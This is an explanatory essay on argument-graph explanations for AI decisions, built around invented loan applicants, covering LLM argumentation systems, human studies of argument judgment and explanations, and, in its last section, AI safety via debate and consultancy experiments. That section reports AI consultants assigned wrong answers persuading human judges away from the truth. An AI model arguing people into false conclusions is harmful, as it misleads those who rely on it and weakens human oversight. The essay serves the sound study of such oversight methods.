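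1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these.
2. In a separate prompt, the model rates each argument from 0 to 100 percent, according to how accurate it is and how well it supports or attacks its target.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

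The claim needs a base score as well. Freedman and colleagues either set it to a neutral 0.5, so that the arguments alone decide, or had the model rate the claim itself. They compared both versions with asking the model directly and with having it write out its reasoning first. The tests used 500 claims on each of three topics, half of them true. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with one argument on each side:

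| Correct answers | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model also rates the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Multi-step general knowledge | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical exam questions | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as written reasoning, which is fair for the version in which the model also rates the claim. When the decision depended on the arguments alone, the system did worse than a direct answer in 21 of 22 combinations of model and topic. GPT-4o, the largest model they tried, scored 74 percent on the medical claims this way, compared with 85 percent when it answered directly. Current models are far more capable than any of those tested and may write and rate arguments better, but they also give better direct answers.

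One of their examples shows how little the arguments sometimes contribute. Mixtral classified the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain as false, both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning, but the argumentative version classified it as true. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scored 0.85, and the attacking argument, that precise records were lacking, scored 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75. DF-QuAD produces that result from those two scores only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the system would have classified it as true without any arguments.

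The graph does let people correct mistakes directly. In another example, Mixtral gave a score of 0.9 to an attacking argument that rested on a fallacy. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the system's answer changed from false to true, which was correct. With a block of written reasoning, a user can only tell the model about the mistake and hope its next answer takes account of it.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that with DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on one side never moves the result towards the other side. But it may leave the result unchanged. If one attack has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 however strong the others are, so a person could refute every other objection without changing the result. *ARGORA* (2026) presents a related system that keeps all base scores strictly between 0 and 1, because extreme scores can leave the rest of the graph with little influence.

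### Using several models

A single model may miss an argument or make one up. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim. They then joined the arguments into one graph and had GPT-4o mini rate them. In one example, GPT-4o mini gave two made-up arguments a score of 0.05, so they barely affected the result.

The tests of MArgE used the same three topics as Freedman and colleagues, but a different test split. The best version of MArgE judged 83.7 percent of the claims about misconceptions correctly, compared with 80.2 percent for GPT-4o mini alone. On general knowledge, MArgE scored 80.4 percent and GPT-4o mini 79.4 percent. On medicine, MArgE scored lower, at 73.3 percent compared with 76.0 percent, possibly because the small models that generated the arguments had less medical knowledge than the model that rated them.

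Those results again depended on having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments, which added about 13 points on average. Merging nearly identical arguments lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so repetition seems to have been less of a problem here than it was for Tomas.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the US bank Capital One, object in *ART* to having one model both write and score the arguments, because models tend to rate their own work more highly. In their system, a separate judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The system then adjusts the arguments' scores based on these comparisons. In a medical example, two arguments that started with equal scores ended at 0.7 and 0.4, and the answer changed from false to true.

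ART did substantially better with a separate judge than when one model did everything. But the judge was larger and more capable than most of the models that wrote the arguments, so the gain may come as much from its ability as from its independence. It is also no easier to find out why a judge model preferred an argument than why another model rated it 0.7.

### Corrections that carry over

If Tomas persuades the second bank that his contract hardly matters, he gets his loan, but the next applicant with a renewable contract has to make the same argument. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system built to avoid this repetition.

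In ArgEval, a language model reads the relevant policy documents once and builds a general argument graph for each option, with a condition attached to each argument. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Because every case uses the same graphs, a correction to a graph also applies to later cases.

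Dejl and colleagues tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model built graphs for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves brain tissue with an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. The researchers then made up 360 patients, labelled them using rules that an oncologist had helped to write and had reviewed, and compared the system's recommendations with those labels.

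Dejl and colleagues tried eight versions of ArgEval with each of two models. By themselves, the models matched the labels 87.8 and 86.3 percent of the time, while ArgEval's results ranged from 44.3 to 88.2 percent. The best version beat the plain model by about two points with Qwen3-30B, but no version beat it with gpt-oss-20b. They think the results vary so much because any flaw in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. ArgEval takes little computing to run, though, and even the version that needed the most text from the model needed less than half as much as the plain model that wrote the least.

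To test whether corrections carry over, they took a version of the model that matched 80.1 percent of the labels and looked at one patient. The model had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable chemotherapy. The graph contained arguments for giving older patients a lower dose of radiotherapy, but the arguments for the higher dose outweighed them. It also contained the right objections to surgery, but the model had failed to apply them to tumours in the thalamus, deep inside the brain.

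The researchers adjusted some radiotherapy scores and clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract. These changes fixed the recommendations for that patient and raised the match rate over the whole set to 87.8 percent, about the same as the plain model's.

That is a big gain from one patient, but the test made it easy. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction about surgery could apply to many other cases. The researchers also knew the right answers and how their system worked, unlike most people who might want to correct such a system. If a correction is wrong, ArgEval will apply it to later patients too.

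### Revising a decision together

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, want to go further and have people and machines work out decisions together. In their example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition the drug treats. A doctor adds that something else about the patient rules the drug out. This new argument attacks the one about treatment, so the system recalculates the whole graph and may now recommend looking for an alternative. The doctor could also reply to an objection from the system, for example by pointing out that the patient's genes make a drug interaction less risky.

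Their design separates the language model, which proposes arguments, from the program that computes which ones to accept. Each argument would also point to the passage it came from, so a person can check for claims the model made up. They contrast this with explanations that let people explore "what ifs" but do not change the system's reasoning.

Vasileiou and colleagues are proposing a research programme, and they acknowledge that it leaves questions nobody has answered yet. Inspecting and correcting a graph might take a doctor more time and mental effort than deciding alone. People may also struggle to find the argument that is wrong, and a correction might not have the right effect on the rest of the graph. They note that these questions can't be answered with most existing tests, which measure separate tasks such as extracting arguments from a text. Language models also tend to do worse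 when such tasks follow one another, because errors in one carry into the next.

### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers argue that a new case should be decided the same way as an earlier one, and judges ask "what if" the facts were different to see whether the argument still holds. The best-known program to do this is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in a 1991 book on reasoning with cases and hypotheticals. HYPO treats a case as a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), one of HYPO's main contributions was a three-step argument.

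Suppose Tomas takes his refusal to an ombudsman who rules on complaints against banks, and that the ombudsman has already decided two similar cases:

| Case | Steady income | High debt | Contract ending soon | Guarantor | Missed payments | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | lend |
| Rossi | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| Tomas | yes | yes | yes | no | no | open |

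Tomas begins by citing Weber, who got a loan with the same income, debt and expiring contract. The bank replies that Weber had a guarantor and Tomas doesn't. It also cites Rossi, who was refused a loan. Tomas answers that Rossi had missed payments, while he has never missed one.

These steps form a graph like Dung's. Tomas has defeated the bank's argument from Rossi, but not its point about the guarantor, so his argument from Weber still fails. If he had a guarantor, the bank's remaining attack would disappear and his argument would succeed. This hypothetical comes directly from the dispute and shows which of the bank's arguments a guarantor would remove.

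Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe systems that draw counterfactuals from past cases. If the person asking doesn't specify a contrast, the system usually takes the most similar past case with the other outcome, which for Tomas is Weber. An explanation based on a real case can't include an impossible value, like the negative grade average that Wachter and colleagues' search produced. But it will only be close to the applicant's situation if the past cases include a similar applicant.

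Changing the facts can also test a rule. Tomas might propose that banks should lend to anyone with a steady income and a guarantor. The ombudsman could ask what should happen if the guarantor were bankrupt. If Tomas agrees that the bank could then refuse, he has to narrow his rule to guarantors who can pay. The question checks whether both of them would accept his reason in other cases, rather than looking for a way to get him the loan. The counterfactual explanations in the previous section take the system's rule as given, so they don't test it.

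Past cases often leave a decision open. Prajescu and Confalonieri explain that a program can represent a precedent as a rule for each side and a third rule that determines which of them wins. In Rossi, the debt, the expiring contract and the missed payments together outweighed a steady income. Rossi doesn't settle whether the debt and the contract would have been enough without the missed payments, and Weber doesn't settle whether a steady income would have been enough without a guarantor.

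Choosing the most similar past case doesn't decide Tomas's case either. Zhong and colleagues prefer the past case that shares the most features with the new one and has the fewest features the new one lacks. Weber and Rossi tie by that standard, since each shares three features with Tomas and has one that he lacks. The program can show the ombudsman exactly which question the precedents leave open, but the ombudsman still has to judge how much a guarantor matters.

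### Are these graphs faithful by construction?

Both Freedman and colleagues and Dejl and colleagues say that their graphs are faithful explanations by design, unlike a model's written reasoning, which may leave out what led to the answer. Freedman and colleagues compare a graph to a decision tree, which consists only of readable rules, so anyone who reads the rules knows how it decides.

This is right about the last step, because anyone can apply DF-QuAD to the four base scores in Tomas's graph and get 0.4. If someone changes a score, the formula determines how the result changes. Nothing else affects the decision once the graph is complete.

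But the language model has already chosen to mention the debt and scored it 0.6, and the graph doesn't show why. Suppose two people send the bank identical applications under different names, and the model scores the debt 0.6 for one and 0.85 for the other. With a steady income at 0.8 and no other arguments, the first applicant ends at 0.6 and gets the loan, while the second ends at 0.475 and doesn't. Each graph correctly shows how the scores led to the decision, but neither includes the name. Someone could discover the problem only by comparing the two applications, which amounts to testing the scores with a "what if".

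More recent systems don't explain their base scores either. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of Freedman and colleagues' system, gets them by asking the model directly. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) likewise prompts the model for a number between 0 and 100 percent. Dejl and colleagues do the same, and cite evidence that this works better than more complex methods. Asking directly may well produce the most accurate scores.

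The gap is widest when the model rates the claim itself, because no argument explains that rating. In Freedman and colleagues' tests and in MArgE, this rating also brought accuracy up to the level of a plain model, so those systems were more accurate when more of the decision went unexplained.

ArgEval is an encouraging exception. Versions in which the model rated each treatment in advance matched 44 to 77 percent of the labels, while those that started every treatment at 0.5 matched 69 to 88 percent. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment can deserve a high rating in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. The arguments in ArgEval also come from published guidelines, so a doctor can look up whether the guideline supports an argument even if she can't find out why the model gave it a score of 0.7.

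Researchers sometimes also use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy to a source text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two people rated graphs that a language model had extracted from texts. The graphs averaged 2.92 out of 3 for adding nothing that the text didn't support. This kind of faithfulness is useful for checking, since an argument that misreports its source is wrong however the model produced it. But a graph can be accurate to its source and still not show why the model included some arguments and left out others.

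A graph can be completely faithful and still be impossible to follow. Yin and colleagues point out that some neural networks are equivalent to weighted argument graphs, with each artificial neuron as an argument and each connection as an attack or a support. Calling the neurons arguments doesn't make the network easier to understand. People can follow Tomas's graph because its arguments are in plain English, but DF-QuAD uses only the numbers and the links. If someone replaced "he has high debt" with "he wears glasses" and left the score at 0.6, the bank would make the same decision.

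## Do people follow the arguments and catch more errors?

People who read an argument graph interpret its words, which the program does not use, and draw on what they already know. A loan officer who reads Tomas's graph might therefore reach a different conclusion from the program and find the graph puzzling, even if it accurately shows how the program reached its conclusion. Some researchers have tested whether people judge arguments as the formal rules do. Others have tested whether people understand a system better, or make better decisions, when it gives reasons.

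### Do people judge arguments as the formal rules do?

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) examined reinstatement, in which a third argument restores the first by defeating the second, which had attacked it. Twenty people read six sets of three short arguments, one argument at a time. In one set, the first argument was that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The second was that the battery must be working because somebody changed it today, and the third was that nobody changed it, because the garage was closed. After each argument, people rated on a seven-point scale how true they thought it was that the car would halt.

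Their confidence fell after the second argument and rose only part of the way back after the third. Under Dung's rules it should have recovered completely, because those rules accept a successfully defended argument just as they accept one that nobody attacked.

Twenty people is a small sample, but Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom gave complete answers (*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*). The average rating was 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and the defence. People mostly agree with Dung about which argument to accept, but they are slightly less sure of it than when it is presented alone.

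The reason is less clear. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that people can think of objections from the start but hold them back for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one. If so, people who see all three arguments at once might keep holding their objections back and give higher ratings. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues showed people all three at once in a second experiment, and the ratings stayed about the same. In a third, they first told people the general rules behind each example, such as that a closed garage can't change a battery. Ratings rose overall, but the gap remained.

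People may have found the defence weak, since Alex could have changed the battery at home. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that experimenters may interpret such examples differently from the people they test. A rule that uses strengths, such as DF-QuAD, also gives only a partial recovery when the defence is weak. Suppose Nora's steady job scores 0.8, her late payments 0.6 and the bank's mistake 0.5. The job argument falls from 0.8 to 0.32 when the late payments attack it, and recovers to 0.56 when the bank's mistake weakens that attack. It would return to 0.8 only if the mistake scored 1.

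Rahwan and colleagues also tested a case on which the formal rules disagree. Suppose Nora says she paid on time and the bank booked the money to the wrong account, while a clerk says she paid nothing that month because the bank had given her a payment holiday. They can't both be right, but either way she did not pay late. The cautious procedure described in the previous section, called grounded semantics, accepts nothing because every argument has an attacker. A less cautious rule, preferred semantics, accepts an argument that survives every consistent way of settling the conflict. There are two such ways in this case, and the argument for lending survives both, so the rule accepts it. In the experiment, people's confidence recovered about as much as it had in the simple case, which fits preferred semantics better.

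People seem to become more cautious when the arguments get complicated. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) tested 61 students on six graphs each, from a set of twelve. Each graph had three to eight arguments. The students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In a typical argument, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. The students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in groups of about three, and then answered again individually.

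Cramer and Guillaume compared the final answers with six formal rules. Guessing would match a third of the answers. Grounded semantics matched 75.0 percent and preferred semantics 68.4 percent. A rule called CF2 matched the most, 75.5 percent, and it can settle some disputes that the other two leave open. Suppose Ann calls Bob a liar, Bob calls Cem a liar and Cem calls Ann a liar. All three also call Dora a liar, and Dora calls Emil a liar. Grounded and preferred semantics leave everyone undecided. Under CF2, we trust Ann, Bob and Cem in turn. Dora turns out to be a liar each time, so we conclude that Emil can be trusted.

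Grounded semantics and CF2 nearly tied because students answered in two different ways. Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of doubt would match it almost perfectly. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 gave answers that fit this strategy. The other 27 seem to have worked through more of the possibilities, and CF2 matched 80 percent of their answers. The remaining 12 students often broke rules that all six semantics share, for instance by accepting both an argument and its attacker.

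These students had a drawing of each graph, worked examples and a group discussion, which is more help than most loan officers would get. Even so, no single rule matched everyone's judgments. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) designed a new rule to fit people's judgments better, and they report that it agrees with the students more closely than any existing rule. But they developed it partly in response to the same data, so it still needs to be tested on other people.

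Using treasure islands as the topic keeps people's own knowledge out of the experiment, but Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, chose flu vaccines, a subject on which many people already have opinions. They collected 80 responses from 69 people to two invented dialogues. In one, a speaker claims that hospital staff don't need the vaccine because a mask is enough, and the other speaker replies that the virus also spreads by touch. Each dialogue had five steps, and at each step people rated how much they agreed with each statement, explained why, and said which statements were reasons for or against others.

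Their answers differed from Dung's model. People used degrees of agreement, while Dung's model only allows them to accept, reject or remain undecided. They saw some statements as supporting others in ways that a graph of attacks can't represent. They also relied on knowledge they did not always mention, and some kept their opinion after learning a correct fact that was new to them. Many disagreed with the researchers about how the statements were connected. These were relatively careful readers, because Polberg and Hunter had removed about half of all entries for poor results on tests of language, attention and comprehension. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory, and it covers only one topic.

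The results favour graphs with support links and degrees of strength, like the one for Tomas. But they also show that people who read the same arguments may not have the same graph in mind. If an officer has heard that Tomas's employer is about to close, she will discount his steady income, but the program won't unless she adds that information.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People using systems in practice seldom have to evaluate a whole graph. The systems give them short reasons, and researchers usually ask them what they think of those reasons.

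Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight doctors about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, fainting, or a psychogenic seizure, which is a non-epileptic seizure with psychological causes. A statistical model chose a diagnosis, and templates turned its output into three types of argument:

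- **Attribution:** because the patient has these two features, this diagnosis is the most likely.
- **Counterfactual:** if these two features had been different, another diagnosis would be the most likely.
- **Exclusion:** because the patient has these two features, another diagnosis can probably be ruled out.

The doctors rated each argument from 1 to 5 on several questions. They found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They considered none of the three types very complete, and most would not use anything similar to explain a case to a colleague. This was surprising because the doctors' own written explanations also often ruled out other diagnoses or listed symptoms. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the system was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, however difficult the case.

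The plausibility ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers had edited the attribution arguments. If one of the two features that most influenced the model was not one that medical experts considered relevant, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature that was. This makes an argument more plausible but less faithful to the model. It hides the model's reliance on an irrelevant feature, which would give a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

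The study also couldn't show whether the arguments helped anyone diagnose a patient. The doctors gave their own diagnosis before they saw any explanation, and in eight of the ten cases all of them were right.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) went further by comparing how well people thought they understood an explanation with how well they did on a test. They analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who read explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Some explanations came from a simple method that changes one fact at a time to a healthy value and reports how much the risk changes. These appeared as text or as a chart. The others came from SHAP, a more complicated method that averages over many combinations of changes, and appeared only as charts.

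The simple method's explanation for Joyce, an invented patient with a predicted risk of 31.9 percent, listed difficulty swallowing as increasing her risk by 30.8 percent. This means her risk would have been about 1.1 percent without that symptom. The six figures in her explanation add up to about 108, so they can't be shares of the 31.9 percent, though it is easy to misread them that way.

In the test, people had to choose the correct description of these percentages from four options, one of which was this misreading. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with the simple method. They were right about 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Neither group's results differed clearly between the simple method and SHAP.

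People's ratings of their own understanding gave a different impression. Out of 10, the public gave the text explanations 6.55 and the SHAP charts 5.62, while the students gave them 6.73 and 6.18. Most people could name the fact with the biggest effect, but they usually couldn't say what its number meant. Among the students, 86 percent named the right fact for at least three of their four patients.

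Rago and colleagues admit that the test may have been too difficult. Still, people's ratings of their own understanding are poor evidence by themselves. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive care doctors by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how well the doctors said they understood explanations and how much those explanations affected what they did.

Shorter explanations might be easier to follow. Winikoff (2026) tested this in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using software agents that choose actions based on their programmed beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. If someone asks why the agent took its own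 card instead of a colleague's, two reasons are enough: it has a card, and it ranks using its own above borrowing one.

Winikoff randomly assigned people to read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. The explanations were about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. The group that read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group that read full ones did, but reported understanding the system better in only one of the six situations. When Winikoff showed everyone both types, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others.

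In one of the two cases where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive explanation may have compared the robot's action with the wrong alternative, or foil. It explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but people may never have expected the robot to toss it. It also left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

Neither type of explanation clearly increased trust compared with giving none. In two situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. Lower trust would be a drawback here, because the systems were trustworthy, but it might be useful if a system had made a mistake. The experiment included no mistakes for people to find, so it can't show which explanations help people find them.

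### From accuracy to error detection

Many other experiments have measured whether people decide correctly with a system's help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 of them from 27 articles. In all 33, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as choosing between two categories.

Haag measured effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores vary from person to person. If accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points from one person to the next, an effect of 0.52 would be an improvement of about 8 points, and 0.09 would be just over 1 point.

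| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 |
| Same comparison, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Same comparison, studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| Same comparison, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The comparison with no help covers about 4,600 people, and the comparison with advice alone covers about 7,700. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice, and the explanations add little. Even that small effect may be overestimated, since the weakest studies report the largest gains. Common weaknesses were unclear random assignment and selective reporting. When Haag left out the four studies with a high risk of bias, the effect of explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

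Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that list how much each fact contributed, 0.07 for those that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The estimate for counterfactuals is very uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be modestly helpful or modestly harmful. It has also dropped as more studies have come in, from 0.17, based on 16 studies, in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024). The overall effect of adding explanations to advice was 0.09 both times.

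Accuracy is a better measure than liking or felt understanding, but it doesn't show whether people catch more of a system's errors. Suppose a system advises officers on 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. The officers might do as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Right advice followed, out of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 72 | 6 | 78 |
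| Advice with explanations | 76 | 2 | 78 |

The explanations have no effect on overall accuracy here, yet the officers catch only a third as many errors. They follow the system more readily in general, which helps when it is right and leads to overreliance when it is wrong. Officers could also catch more errors but reject more good advice. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, but Haag's averages combine them.

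### When the reader has something to verify

A supporter of human-like explanations could reply that these averages combine very different tasks, and that an explanation's usefulness may depend on whether the reader can check it. Nora can compare "you paid late twice" with her bank statement. But someone judging whether a comment is offensive can already read the whole comment, so learning which words influenced the system gives them nothing new to check. Haag cites an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which such explanations did not help people notice when a system had misjudged offensive comments.

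Haag's interpretation partly supports the reply. It draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when information comes in a form that suits their task. A counterfactual might help someone explore how a system works but only slow down someone who needs to sort cases quickly. On this view, the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the reader's task.

The data offer weaker support. If explanations helped a lot in some tasks and did harm in others, the results should vary widely. They varied moderately, and most of that variation came from five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice. When Haag removed those five, the remaining results were fairly consistent and the average effect was still only 0.10. Explanations may have made a real difference in a few tasks, but the data show little sign of a large group of tasks where they work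 well.

However, the meta-analysis could have missed such tasks. It has no separate category for argument graphs. It also excludes studies in which people predicted the system's answer, so it provides no evidence about simulatability.

In Celar and Byrne's experiments, people resisted a faulty app only on a topic they knew. This also suggests that having something to check against matters more than how an explanation is worded.

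A direct test would give people files with known errors, along with the records needed to find them. Some people would get only the system's advice, and others would also get its arguments. Arguments would probably help most with factual errors, like the late payment that Nora's bank had recorded wrongly, because the reader can see which record to look up. They would help less with a bad score. An officer can see that the system gave Tomas's debt 0.85, but nothing in his file shows what the score should have been. The hardest error to catch may be the omission of a good argument, since nothing in the explanation would prompt the officer to look for it.

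## Does hearing both sides help people judge correctly?

An officer is more likely to hear an argument that one system left out if a second system argues the opposite case. Courts hear both parties for much the same reason. Some AI researchers want to adapt this idea by having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides between them.

### Why an opponent might help

The psychological case comes from Mercier and Sperber, who argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Most psychologists who have considered the question think it exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them, but some speakers try to mislead them, so listeners consider how far to trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince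 them by starting from something they accept and showing that the conclusion follows.

If this is right, people should reason differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against her own view, so she produces only arguments for it, which would explain confirmation bias. A listener has good reason to be stricter. In two experiments, people wrote arguments about reasoning problems and then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in the other rejected their own argument.

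Suppose a system gives an officer only arguments for refusing Tomas. If she already wants to refuse him, she is unlikely to look for objections, and the system won't supply any. If two systems argue for opposite answers, each can be as one-sided as a human speaker, because the other presents the opposing case. The officer then only has to judge arguments that aren't her own, which people should do comparatively well.

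It shouldn't matter much that the speakers are machines. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's standing to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it for a given amount of effort. For example, a mathematical proof convinces experts even if a dishonest person wrote it. They also describe a test in which people seemed to rate equally strong arguments the same whether or not they trusted the source. Still, an officer who trusts a system heavily might not try to understand its arguments.

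The main objection to the theory is that people are also biased when they listen. They favour arguments for their own side, which psychologists call myside bias. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies that found this bias when people evaluated evidence as well as when they produced arguments. In these studies, open-minded people showed about as much of it as anyone else. According to *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, research conflicts on whether analytical thinkers are better at setting their own views aside.

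Mercier and Sperber can explain some of this, since they expect listeners to compare new claims with old beliefs. But hearing both sides would be pointless if listeners only ever accepted what they already believed, so the case for AI debate depends on whether a good argument can change the mind of someone who starts out wrong.

### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. It is a game with four steps:

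1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

In one example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each system picks out the most damaging point it can find against the other's answer.

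Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, no better than guessing between two answers.

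In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, 78 percent after hearing a single consultant argue for one answer, and 60 percent without help. AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. However, the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

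In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with AI systems as judges. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, the judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, which included mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the passages the debaters quoted.

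Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a bank's system argues for the decision it has made. The judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they were much better at spotting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

### Judges who start out wrong

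In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of opposing claims about each.

Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that roughly half the people began with the false belief. Each person then chose between two more specific claims, and the false claim always fitted the false belief. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and then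 gave up because they weren't viable.

People then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, they questioned a single copy that defended one of the claims.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
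| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, corrected at least as large a share of the wrong answers as debate did. But it also led 44 percent of the people who started with the right answer to abandon it, compared with 11 percent for debate. People in consultancy were about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it, which does not fit Mercier and Sperber's description of discerning listeners. They also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

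The debates helped people who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy on the specific claims rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy among the others rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. This is some evidence against the objection that people accept only what fits their views, although those who began with the false belief also had more room to improve.

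The overall result of 57.6 percent is also close to chance. Of the 92 people, 53 were right, while guessing would give 46 on average. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 47 and 68 percent.

The gain of 16 points looks large partly because accuracy started so low. Carro and colleagues had deliberately included people with false beliefs and written false claims that would appeal to them. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen from 41 to about 50 percent. Guessing can't fully explain the result, because coin tosses would have turned about 19 of the 38 initially right answers wrong, and only four changed. So the debates did help, but people's judgments were still far from reliable. The debate and consultancy groups finished nine points apart, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

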